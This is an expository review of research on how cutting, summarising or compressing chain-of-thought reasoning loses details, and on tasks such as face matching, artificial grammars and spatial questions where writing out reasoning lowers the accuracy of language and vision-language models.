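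The researchers conclude that the information in a trace is spread over the whole chain, not concentrated in a few tokens that a simple rule could find. The result for random tokens supports this, since any third of the trace was nearly enough once the original hidden states were restored. The result for numbers fits less well, because "keep the tokens with digits" is a simple rule and 9% of the trace was enough. A number near the end of a trace may be the answer itself, or its hidden state may already reflect the finished answer. Saving only the states from before the answer is first stated would distinguish these possibilities, and would also remove a problem that affects the patches of Mehrafarin and colleagues.

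The models did very badly when given only the tokens at the ends of lines and sentences, even with those tokens' original states. This is surprising, because the state at a full stop might be expected to summarize its sentence. However, a trace contains few such tokens, so the models had fewer tokens to use than in the other conditions.

### Short and long versions of the same reasoning

Deleting parts of a trace changes its content as well as its length. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wang and Reid (2026) tried to change only the length. They had a model write terse and verbose versions of each trace from four models on eight sets of problems. They kept the versions that preserved the original operations and intermediate results, according to either a classifier based on the structure of the calculation or a language model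 judge. Then they masked the numbers so that the model couldn't copy the answer, and had it finish the problem while it could still see the question.

In 25 of the 32 combinations of model and problem set, the verbose version did better on at least one of the two checks. With the language model as judge, the gain was usually 1 to 4 percentage points, and many of the differences were too small to rule out chance. Some differences were much larger. OLMo-2-7B gained 27.6 points on a task that involved joining letters, and Qwen3-30B lost 20.6 points on a task that involved tracking a coin through a series of flips.

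When the researchers hid the numbers more thoroughly, the gap on arithmetic problems widened to a median of 3.24 times its original size. This makes sense for the crates solution, where removing the numbers reduces "12 + 6 + 15 = 33" to blanks and operators, while a longer version would still mention adding up the undamaged crates from three deliveries. Padding the terse version to the same length with unrelated prose gave little or no benefit, so the improvement didn't come from the extra processing. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the prose became valuable once the model could no longer get the same information elsewhere. Wang and Reid caution that text with every number removed is very unlike anything a model normally reads, so the size of the effect is only a rough guide.

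The conference version of *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* also includes an experiment with quiz questions that reveal their clues one at a time. Naming a person or thing in the trace raised its log-probability as the answer by 12 to 17 nats, which multiplies the probability by at least 160,000. The probability of competing answers didn't fall by a corresponding amount. Whether a longer trace helped or hurt therefore depended on whether it named the right answer or a wrong one.

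Rewritten traces differ in style from a model's own, so Wang and Reid also compared pairs of unedited solutions from 25 models. Both solutions in a pair came from the same model and answered the same question with the same plan, but one was at least one and a half times as long. On MATH-500, the longer solutions scored half a point lower than the shorter ones for 13 independently trained reasoning models, but 1.9 points higher for five models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In the pairs where the longer solution won, its extra text more often contained checks of the result. Restating or elaborating on a step made no difference.

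If models regularly left out details they needed because they wrote too briefly, the longer solutions should have done better generally, but for most reasoning models they didn't. This is fairly good evidence that brevity is not a common cause of lost details, at least in mathematics. But it can't rule out that both solutions are missing the same detail. For example, two solutions that follow the same plan may both add up 36 crates, one in a line and the other in a paragraph.

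### Before and after the answer appears

The effect of a cut also depends on where it falls. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) shortened traces from the end. For each of 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500, they looked for the shortest opening from which the model still gave the right answer when forced to stop. On average, they could remove 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and benchmark. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough for at least half of the traces.

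These figures probably overstate how much of the reasoning is unnecessary. The search began with one step rather than none, so a problem the model could have answered without any reasoning counts as one with a long, redundant trace. The researchers also accepted the first cut that led to the right answer. A long trace has dozens of possible cuts, and the model may reach the right answer by chance at one and fail at the next. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) deals with the first problem in a similar experiment by leaving out questions the model answers correctly with no trace.

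Zhai and colleagues also gave the same openings to a different model, GPT-4o mini, which could do without 31% to 60% of the steps. The difference was greatest for the traces of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Qwen3 could do without about 91% of the steps in its own traces, while GPT-4o mini could do without only 31% to 34% of them. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 is particularly good at getting answers out of text in its own style. This would fit the argument that a model with different weights can't recompute what was in the hidden states of the model that wrote the trace. But GPT-4o mini may be worse at finishing the problems, and a comparison between equally capable models would be more informative.

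Zhen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Overthinking*, divided traces at the point where the correct answer first appears. In the ordinary traces of two small reasoning models, between 29% and 55% of the text came after that point, depending on the model and the problems. They then used reinforcement learning in two stages to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model write less. They first penalised text after the correct answer until it made up only 9% of the trace, and accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024 hardly changed. Next they penalised repetitive passages before the answer, and accuracy fell, most on AIME. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

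Zhen and colleagues think that the second stage removed explanations that link one step to the next, leaving jumps that were too large for the model. This result is the clearest sign in these studies that leaving things out of a trace can make a model answer incorrectly. But the researchers trained the model instead of deleting text, so it may also have learned to reason differently. They also added the second penalty on top of the first, when the model had less text to spare. And they measured repetition by how similar neighbouring passages were, so a model could avoid the penalty as easily by skipping a step as by cutting a repeated one.

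Finding the first correct answer also requires the answer key. In ordinary use, a model or its user has to decide when to stop without knowing whether the current answer is right. *CALM* (2026) tested a rule that stops the reasoning as soon as two trial answers in a row agree. On competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 46.0% right with this rule, compared with 56.4% with the full trace. Some of the text after a first answer therefore corrects it. If a model first arrives at 144 and later goes back to the three damaged crates, cutting the trace at 144 removes the passage that would have led it to 132.

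## Replacing details with a summary

When researchers delete parts of a trace, the remaining words are still the model's own, whereas a summary is new text. Whoever writes the summary has to decide what matters, often before anyone knows the answer. If the summary omits a detail the model needs, the model can't look for it in the original once that has been discarded.

### Extracting the facts before reasoning

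Some methods summarise the question. In *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) had a model turn each mathematics question into a numbered list of facts and a short statement of what to find. A model then solved the problem from this summary without seeing the original question. In one example, Eve wants to buy fruit to eat more healthily, an apple costs $2, and a pear costs one and a half times as much. The list must include the two prices but can leave out why Eve wants fruit.

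The table shows the percentage of problems on which Qwen3-14B got at least one right answer in five attempts:

| Problems | Original question | List by GPT-5 mini | List by Qwen3-14B itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (easy word problems) | 97.0 | 95.7 | 94.0 |
| GSM-Hard | 71.9 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| MATH-500 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

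GPT-5 mini's lists shortened the reasoning by half to two thirds on the first three sets, with little loss of accuracy. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the drops with those lists amount to one problem per year. But a problem counted as solved if just one of five attempts was right. Under such a lenient standard, the share of attempts the model got right could have fallen more than the scores show.

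The gain on GSM-Hard came from the model no longer correcting implausible numbers. This set replaces the numbers in GSM8K questions with unusual ones, sometimes with absurd results. In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with 4,933,828 and sells the rest for $2 each. Given the original question, the model treated the large number as a typo, changed it to 4.933828 and answered $16.13. Given the list and an instruction to use only the facts provided, it answered minus $9,867,630, which follows from the numbers in the question. Struppek and colleagues acknowledge that a clearer instruction might produce the same improvement with the original question.

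They also describe rare cases in which the list left out the instruction to give the answer as a percentage, so the model calculated correctly but answered 0.05 instead of 5%. This can happen because the extractor's prompt limits the list to information directly relevant to the answer and doesn't allow the extractor to solve the problem. The extractor therefore has to judge relevance without working through the solution.

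Giving the original question back along with the list raised the score on MATH-500 from 98.6% to 99.2%, or three more problems out of 500. But the list alone also reached 99.2% when the researchers shortened the instructions, so the gain doesn't prove that the question restored missing details.

Comparing extractors gives better evidence of loss. Qwen3-14B could solve nearly all the MATH-500 problems from the original text. It scored 97.2% when it worked from lists written by a model of its own size, 92.8% with lists from a 4-billion-parameter model and 41.2% with lists from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The smallest model hardly ever produced a list in the required format, which probably explains much of its failure. The 4-billion-parameter model got the format right 99.8% of the time, so its lists must have omitted or misstated something.

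### Reasoning through successive summaries

Other methods summarise the reasoning while it is still going on. A long trace is expensive, because every new token has to attend to all the earlier ones, and it can outgrow the amount of text a model can read at once. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. The model writes a block of reasoning, typically several hundred to several thousand tokens long.
2. It states the outcome of the block in a short summary.
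3. The software removes the block.
4. The model continues from the question and the summary, and the loop repeats until it gives an answer.

In *InftyThink* (2025), the model decides when to stop and summarise, then keeps only the question and its latest summary. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) clears the text after a fixed number of tokens, such as 8,000, and copies the last part over word for word instead of using a summary. The model loses an early result unless it repeats that result near the end of the text being cleared, so training has to teach it to do that.

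Three projects compare this kind of reasoning with full traces. In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) split existing traces wherever the model had written something like "Wait" or "Hmm". They had a larger model summarise each block and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the result. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a similar method at Microsoft for *MEMENTO*, but chose more carefully where to cut and what to keep. Both methods keep all the earlier summaries. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added reinforcement learning to *InftyThink*, rewarding the model when a whole chain of blocks and summaries ended in a right answer.

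All three report accuracy on AIME, in percent. The lengths are those of the summaries used in training:

| Source and model | Length of a summary | AIME year | Full trace | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarwar and colleagues, Llama-Nemotron-8B | 103 tokens on average | 2024 | 63.3 | 46.7 |
| Kontonis and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 194 tokens on average | 2026 | 64.7 | 57.3 |
| Kontonis and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 194 tokens on average | 2026 | 74.1 | 72.6 |
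| Yan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | at most 1,000 tokens | 2024 | 38.8 | 50.9 |
| Yan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | at most 1,000 tokens | 2024 | 50.3 | 52.3 |

The largest loss is in the first row. The blocks averaged 688 tokens before summarising, and removing them lowered the average score across seven mathematics benchmarks from 73.6% to 67.2%. Sarwar and colleagues suggest the score fell because their simple splitting rule can cut a step in half, and because the model can't recover a block's conclusion if the summary misses or misreads it. Some of the drop may instead come from the extra round of training given to the model that worked without the blocks.

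Stating the outcomes did not hurt performance as long as the blocks remained visible to the model. A model trained to write the outcomes averaged 73.6%, compared with 71.0% after ordinary training on the same problems. A version with meaningless filler in place of the outcomes reached 72.2%, so part of the gain probably came from the extra length.

The harm was greater on hard problems. Removing the blocks lowered the score of Sarwar and colleagues' model by 3.6 points on MATH-500 and by 16.6 on AIME, which is five problems out of 30. None of the Microsoft models lost as much as a point on MATH-500, and the 8-billion-parameter one gained slightly. Hard problems take more blocks, so there are more chances for a summary to omit something that a later step needs. The larger Qwen3 model lost less than the smaller one, perhaps because it wrote better summaries or was better at working out missing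 steps again.

Models can recover from most of these losses by trying a problem again. Kontonis and colleagues let their models try each problem from three years of AIME 64 times. The share of problems solved at least once was, on average, only 2.6 percentage points lower for the models with summaries than for the original models. Each attempt produces different blocks and summaries, so a detail lost in one attempt may survive in another. Reinforcement learning also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2026 from 57.3% to 64.9%, level with the model that kept its full traces. However, the full-trace model had no reinforcement learning and might also have improved with it.

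In Yan and colleagues' comparison, both kinds of model did have reinforcement learning, and the ones that summarised scored higher. Across four benchmarks, however, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced about 20,000 tokens per problem with summaries and 14,500 without, and the extra reasoning may account for its higher score. The 4-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning is a fairer test of the summaries, because its two versions wrote similar amounts. It averaged 53.7% with summaries and 53.8% with full traces. At that stage, discarding everything except the question and up to about a thousand tokens of summary seems to have barely affected its score.

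Who writes the summary also matters. Before reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on AIME 2024 when another model summarised its blocks, scoring 32.4% instead of 29.5%. After reinforcement learning, it did worse with the other model's summaries, scoring 48.4% instead of 50.9%. It had apparently learned to write down what it would need later, which an outside summariser has to predict. Interrupting the model at fixed or random times, instead of letting it choose when to summarise, also lowered its score by 2.5 to 3 percentage points.

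*MEMENTO* (2026), a separate system with the same name as Microsoft's, uses a similar idea to answer questions about whole books. A model based on Qwen3-8B learned to take notes as it read, with at most 20,000 tokens in view, and the method raised its accuracy from 36.9% to 67.8%. The model could also go back when it had low confidence in an answer. But a model may not detect that its notes are missing a detail. Late in training, this one flagged only 30 to 40% of its wrong answers, so many errors never led to a second attempt.

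### The same summary with different hidden states

The summaries in the Microsoft system preserve information beyond their words. The model computes each summary's hidden states while it can still read the block, and the software keeps the summary's keys and values after it removes the block. To test how much this extra information helps, Kontonis and colleagues left the words of every summary unchanged but recomputed the keys and values from the question and the summaries alone. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

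Recomputing the states from a full trace would change nothing. Here the text that shaped the states is gone, so the words of the summaries lacked something the model was using.

The fifteen-point drop probably overstates how much information a written summary has to lose. This model was trained to write summaries while the original states remained available, so it had no practice working without them. Yan and colleagues' models carry over only text, but they matched or beat full traces on average. With the right training, a model can evidently put more of what it needs into the words.

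### Which details disappear

The details a summary keeps depend a good deal on what its writer is looking for. Kontonis and colleagues used versions of GPT-5 to write the summaries for their training data and to grade them out of ten. Only 28% of the summaries scored at least eight, the pass mark, on the first try. Those that failed were often missing formulas or intermediate values that later blocks needed. After feedback, such as a note that the formula K² − 3K + 3 was missing, 92% passed.

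The grader gave up to seven of its ten points for formulas, numbers and named methods. It had no separate score for conditions, exceptions or rejected approaches, although the instructions to the writer mention rejected approaches. A summary could therefore pass without saying that a formula holds only for positive numbers. Such omissions are hard to spot because a summary with all its numbers looks complete. A short qualification, such as the three damaged crates, is easy to lose in the same way.

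Summaries can also lose information about failed attempts. Sarwar and colleagues asked their summariser for the most important conclusion of each block. If the model tries a method that doesn't work, a summary that reports only the block's last result leaves out the reason for giving up, and the model may try the same method again. Because the blocks end where the model writes "Wait", a summary can also present a result as settled when the model goes on to correct it in the next block. The correction is then kept only if the next summary includes it.

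A detail can change as well as disappear. In *HybridThinker*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that compress each reasoning step into nine vectors instead of a written summary. In one problem, Dasha goes on nine carnival rides that each cost two tickets, at $2 a ticket, while David pays $30 for a bracelet that covers all nine. The model correctly calculated that a ride costs $4, but later used $8 and concluded that David saves $42 instead of $6. It still had access to the ticket price and the number of tickets per ride in the question, so it could have recalculated the cost.

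The model in that example used LightThinker, a method that discards each step as soon as it has compressed it. HybridThinker also keeps the original step available for the next three steps. With Qwen2.5-7B, LightThinker averaged 62.9% on four benchmarks, while both HybridThinker and a model with full traces averaged 68.8%. The tie depends on GPQA, a set of science questions on which HybridThinker beat the full traces by over ten points. On the other three benchmarks, full traces averaged 79.3%, HybridThinker 75.7% and LightThinker 71.5%, so keeping the steps a little longer recovered about half of the accuracy LightThinker lost. This suggests that many of the details lost in compression matter mainly for the next few steps. Keeping steps for longer than that lowered accuracy.

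### Digests of other problems

In all these cases, the model needs the details of the problem it is solving. When the details belong to a different problem, a summary can work better than the original. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected traces that a Google model had written for 59,000 problems. When another model had a new problem, a search system gave it the three most relevant texts from the collection as hints. The researchers tried full traces, pieces of 512 tokens, and three kinds of rewritten summary, which gave either a clean procedure, the core idea, or the likely mistakes and how to avoid them.

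These are the percentages of correct answers on AIME 2025 and 2026:

| Hints | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Full traces | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Pieces of traces | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Digest: procedure | 91.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 |
| Digest: core idea | 88.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Digest: likely mistakes | 93.3 | 81.7 | 76.7 |

Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that digests consistently do better than raw traces. The best digest in each case did beat the full traces, including on their science and programming tests. The comparison with short pieces is much closer. Across the three models and three benchmarks, no single kind of digest beat the pieces in more than four of the nine comparisons. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model less text, whether or not the text is rewritten.

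It makes sense that the digests do little harm here, since the method carries over to the new problem and the old numbers are useless for it. The digest of likely mistakes also keeps information that ordinary summaries tend to leave out. One AIME problem asks for the smallest set of integers that can have exactly 4,040 "cousins", which are sets that pair off with it in a certain way. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed all eight attempts without hints, and it didn't solve the problem with full traces either. With digests of mistakes from related problems, it succeeded seven times out of eight.

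### Rewording a solution for a listener

A summary can also come after the model has finished reasoning, when it can no longer affect the model's own answer. A spoken assistant needs such a summary because people can't easily follow a page of equations by ear. Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*, let a model reason as usual and then had a smaller model reword the result for speech. The smaller model cut the average GSM8K solution from 154 words to 42. A language model then judged whether the answer in the final text was right.

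The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B. SciBench is a set of university-level science problems, whose solutions often involve complicated formulas.

| Method | GSM8K | SciBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 92.7 | 50.7 |
| Reasoning, then rewording | 93.2 | 47.4 |
| Prompt to answer in a speech-friendly way | 87.6 | 45.1 |
| Training to answer in a speech-friendly way | 68.7 | 22.0 |

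Rewording made almost no difference on GSM8K, where the answer is usually a single number. It lowered the score on SciBench by 3.3 points, and GPT-4o mini lost a similar amount. The size of the rewriter mattered more on SciBench, the harder set. When the solution was reworded piece by piece, a rewriter with 3 billion parameters scored 47.3% on SciBench and one with half a billion scored 42.1%. The rewriters had trained on GSM8K but not on SciBench, so unfamiliar material may explain part of the loss.

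The last row of the table shows a different and much larger kind of loss. That model had learned to produce the short spoken version without writing out the solution first. In most cases it probably never did the work, rather than doing it and leaving steps out of the report. GPT-4 failed in the same way in the experiment where it had to decode a cipher without writing down the letters.

In Woo and colleagues' SciBench results, the reworded solutions had more wrong answers than the reasoning model's originals. The originals were already written when the rewriter received them, so if the judge graded both versions correctly, the rewording caused the additional errors. These results count against Woo and colleagues' argument that rewording adds no new risk of factual errors because the rewriter only rephrases what the reasoning model produced.

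People who use commercial reasoning models can be in the same position as the listener, because some companies show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw trace. If the model itself still works from the full trace, the summary doesn't affect its answer. But a reader who wants to check that answer has only the summary. If a condition or a failed attempt is missing from it, they can't tell whether it was missing from the trace too or the summariser left it out.

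## Faces, artificial grammars and spatial images: tasks that words describe badly

The details missing from summaries, such as a formula or the price of a carnival ride, would each have fitted into a few words, but other details are hard to put into words. People can often recognise a face they have seen only once, yet a description such as "a middle-aged man with short brown hair" fits many faces. A model that reasons in words may be unable to write down details like these when it needs them. Psychologists found a similar problem in people long before anyone looked for it in models.

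### Describing a face from memory

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some later spent five minutes describing the robber in writing, while others did an unrelated task. Everyone then tried to pick him out of eight photographs. Of those who had described him, 38% succeeded, compared with 64% of the others. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

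Later studies suggested a smaller effect, so many laboratories repeated the experiment with the original video and photographs. *Contribution to Alonga et al (2014). Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and Aucoin, 2014) describes two rounds. In the first, 31 laboratories had people describe the robber straight after the video, do a crossword for 20 minutes, and then look at the photographs. Describing him lowered the share of correct choices by 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). The instructions for this round had put the tasks in the wrong order by mistake. In the second round, 22 laboratories put the crossword before the description, as Schooler and Engstler-Schooler had done in their first study. The drop was 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5), and every laboratory found one. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* also reports the effect with different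 materials.

The smaller drop in the first round suggests that describing a face has a partly temporary effect, because a crossword afterwards shouldn't have helped much if the written description had simply replaced the memory of the face. But people in that round also described the robber while their memory was fresh, so their descriptions may have been better. Alogna and colleagues point out that their design can't separate the effects of the two delays.

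*Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reviews possible reasons why describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. People may rely on what they wrote, including its mistakes. That can't be the whole explanation, because in several experiments people who described one face also became worse at recognising faces they had not described, and in another, describing a car made people worse at recognising a face. Describing may instead shift people's attention to separate features when they need to see the face as a whole. This would fit the finding that the effect disappeared when people listened to music or worked on a maze before the lineup.

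Describing a face may also make people more cautious. In the replications, the robber was always among the photographs, so "not present" was always wrong. That answer made up a larger share of the errors among people who had described him. If describing changes people's caution or the way they look at faces, their visual memory may still be intact.

People can convey a fair amount about a face in words. In *Let's talk about faces*, two people each looked at one photograph and tried to decide by talking whether both photographs showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, about 10% less often than people who saw both photographs. They did worse only when the photographs showed different people, whom they too often judged to be the same person. The researchers suspect that when one person described a feature, the other tended to agree that their own photograph had it too.

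### Matching faces in writing

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether writing out reasoning makes models from 2024 do worse on six tasks where thinking in words makes people do worse. In the face task, a model saw one face and had to find the same person among five other pictures. An image generator made all the faces in a problem from the same description of seven features, including age group, eye colour and hair type, so listing those features couldn't identify the right face. The models either answered at once or were first told "Let's think step by step".

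These are the percentages of correct answers on 500 problems. Guessing would give 20%.

| Model | Direct answering | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2 | 6.0 |

All six models did worse with written reasoning, although the difference for the larger InternVL2 model could be due to chance. The two InternVL2 models scored worse than guessing because they often answered that all the pictures showed the same person. The other four models could clearly tell the faces apart to some extent, and three of them lost between 11 and 14 points when they wrote out their reasoning first.

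In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 easier problems in which the five faces had different descriptions, so words could tell them apart. Its score fell from 61% with direct answers to 32% with written reasoning, more than twice the drop on the original problems. This result counts against the obvious explanation for the original drop, that the models reduced each face to a description that fitted all of them. If the drop came mainly from features that words can't express, it should have been smaller on the easier problems.

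One of GPT-4o's failures on the original problems suggests that writing out reasoning might also commit a model to a weak argument. GPT-4o wrote that two pictures showed the same ear shape and hairstyle, and it chose the wrong picture. Hairstyle was a poor clue because the generator had given every face the same hair length, colour and type. Unlike the witnesses to the robbery, GPT-4o didn't have to rely on memory, because it could still see all six pictures when it answered.

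*VLMs Need Words* (2026) provides better evidence that models struggle to use some visual details because those details have no name. The researchers tested vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on matching parts of objects, artificial shapes and faces. The models did much better when what they had to match had a name, even though their hidden states also contained the information needed to match the unnamed items. For unnamed details, the models fell back on unreliable or invented descriptions.

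Teaching the models arbitrary names for the unfamiliar items improved their performance. An arbitrary name doesn't describe a shape, so this suggests that a missing label was part of the problem. Training the models on the matching task generalised even better and didn't depend on names, so the limit comes at least partly from how the models have learned to compare images.

A counting experiment in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) may reflect the same problem. People and models counted between one and eight irregular shapes. When the shapes overlapped, people stayed fairly accurate but models became much worse. The models did significantly better when each overlapping shape had its own colour. Budny and colleagues had predicted this, because a model that reasons in words can refer to "the red one" and "the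 green one" but has no short way to refer to one of five identical blue shapes. But different colours also make the edges of overlapping shapes easier to see, so the improvement may not depend on words.

How much of an image a description preserves also depends on the model that writes it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes tests in which models repeatedly turned an image into a caption and the caption back into an image. With some models the image drifted from the original within a few rounds, while with others it stayed close.

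### Rules behind strings of letters

The second task on which Liu and colleagues found losses is text-only. They created 100 artificial grammars, each a small network of points joined by arrows, with a letter on every arrow. Any path from the start of the network to its end spells a valid string. A model received 15 valid strings and had to decide whether a new one followed the same rules. Each invalid string differed from a valid one by a single letter. People can learn to do this without being able to explain how, and in some studies they did worse when told to work out the rules in words.

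On an artificial grammar test where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% when it wrote out its reasoning. Writing out reasoning also lowered the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B by 6 to 9 percentage points, and those of three other Llama models by about 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher with written reasoning (67.7%) than without it (65.9%), but both scores were far below GPT-4o's for direct answers. On simpler grammars with four points instead of six, GPT-4o's score fell from 83.7% to 66.5% when it wrote out its reasoning. On grammars with three points, it scored 100% both ways.

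The largest loss in the paper, 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7% on 440 of the problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on them when it answered directly. Other differences between the models could explain some of that gap. GPT-4o itself scored 62.5% with written reasoning on what appears to be the same set of problems, so a drop of about 31 points is the fairer figure. The o1-preview result still suggests that training a model to reason at length, at least as OpenAI did it in 2024, did not prevent the loss.

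The rules here could have been written in words, because a network of six points is easy to describe and the strings are already text. In the failed solution that Liu and colleagues print, GPT-4o rejected the valid string DGBDQC because it had six letters, claiming that all the examples had seven. Nine of the 15 examples had fewer than seven, and the model could have checked this by counting, since all 15 were in its context.

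A short written argument could also have pointed to the right answer, because every pair of neighbouring letters in DGBDQC (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) occurs somewhere in the examples. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for such pairs, its score with written reasoning rose only to 68.4%. Having the model write several lines of thought and vote on the best one brought the score to 64.6%. The model was evidently better at recognising a familiar-looking string in a single step than at stating or applying a rule for it.

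*The Curse of CoT* (2025) came to a similar conclusion about tasks in which a model has to infer a pattern from examples. The researchers distinguished the pattern a model wrote down from the one it appeared to have recognised without writing it. They found that models were poor at working out patterns in writing and that the resulting mistakes lowered their accuracy. When a model answered correctly after written reasoning, unwritten recognition had often made up for a wrong written rule. This resembles the crates solution in which the model writes 36 crates but answers 132. The model still had access to the examples after writing a rule, but the rule could lead it to an answer that didn't fit them.

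### A general rule and ten licence plates

Liu and colleagues' test with exceptions shows even more clearly that a model can neglect details in its input. They showed a model ten vehicles, one at a time, and asked whether each belonged to class A or class B. After every guess they told the model the right answer, and they went through the list up to 15 times, in a new order each time. One feature, such as "drives on glaciers" or "drives in jungles", predicted the class for eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also had a different licence plate, so a model could get every class right by looking up the answer it had been given for that plate. All the earlier vehicles, guesses and corrections stayed in the model's input.

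The table shows the average number of passes through the list before a model got all ten right:

| Model | Direct answering | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

GPT-4o did better with written reasoning on the first pass, when it had not yet seen any of the plates. It then stalled at about eight correct answers out of ten, which is the share of vehicles that follow the general rule. When it answered directly, it usually got all ten right by the second or third pass.

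Abstraction did harm here because a rule about climates replaced ten particulars that the model could have looked up. The particulars were easy to write, since a plate is six characters long. In one variant, Liu and colleagues replaced the plate with a "licence plate type" of 0 or 1 that always matched the class. "Type 0 means class A" is even simpler than the climate rule and has no exceptions. With direct answers, GPT-4o needed 1.8 passes on average to learn the list. With written reasoning, it failed to learn the list within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials. The written reasoning seems to have relied more on features with an apparent meaning, such as jungles and glaciers, than on an arbitrary code.

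The researchers then changed the instructions. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate helped only a little, and with written reasoning it learned the whole list in 11 of 30 trials. Telling it to check first whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate worked much better, and it succeeded in 14 of 15 trials. With both instructions, it got every vehicle right on the second pass in all 15 trials, as it did with direct answers.

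Written reasoning could therefore carry the details this task needed, but the model didn't use it that way by default. The successful prompt isn't a general remedy, because it named the feature that mattered, which the model would normally have to find without help. No comparable prompt restored performance on the grammars, and Liu and colleagues don't report one for faces.

### Where people do worse and models do not

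On the other three tasks, written reasoning had no consistent effect. One asked whether two statements could both be true. People become worse at noticing that two statements are inconsistent if they first explain how both could be true. With written reasoning, GPT-4o improved from about 52% to 94% on the two larger sets of statements, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost between 4 and 8 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that models benefit from having formal logic in their training data, while the people in the original study had not learned formal logic.

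Another task required choosing the best of four apartments from 80 statements about each. People do badly when they deliberate over that many features, perhaps because they can't hold them all in memory. A model has every statement in its context and can add up their importance in writing. When the best apartment was clearly better than the rest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95% with written reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with it, but mainly because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning. Writing generally helped even though this task involved far more details than the vehicle task, so the number of details alone doesn't explain the losses.

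The last task showed a picture of two glasses and asked how full one must be for both to spill at the same angle. This is hard to describe in words, and people do better when they imagine tilting the glasses. Writing out reasoning didn't significantly change the accuracy of any of the five models. But they scored only 35% to 42% when answering directly on a four-option test, so they had little spatial skill for writing to disrupt.

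Liu and colleagues chose these six tasks because people do worse on them when they think in words. The average loss from written reasoning on these tasks was unusually large. The team drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier measurements of the effect of written reasoning, and none had a larger average loss. Their results are a good guide to where losses occur, but not to how common they are.

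### Spatial questions about pictures

The positions of objects in a picture are easier to put into words than a face, but harder than arithmetic. "The cup is to the left of the plate" is easy to write, but an exact position or the angle of a chair is not. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, tested seventeen models on thirteen sets of multiple-choice questions about the positions, distances, orientation and movement of objects. They ran each model with a basic prompt and with one that also told it to write out its thinking. Written reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 3% across a range of models.

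The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a widely used open model, fell from 62.7% to 59.7%, with drops on eleven of the thirteen sets. The largest drop, from 83.8% to 76.1%, was on questions about depth and distance. The largest gain was less than two points, on another set about three-dimensional space.

Kancheti and colleagues also tested eight models that other researchers had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained to reason about images. Seven of them did worse with their own reasoning prompts than the original model did with the basic prompt. Six of the eight improved with the basic prompt, though by less than two points each. One of the other two, GThinker, fell by 23 points without its reasoning prompt because it often produced only blank lines. This drop shows that the model had come to depend on a format, and isn't evidence that its reasoning helped it interpret images.

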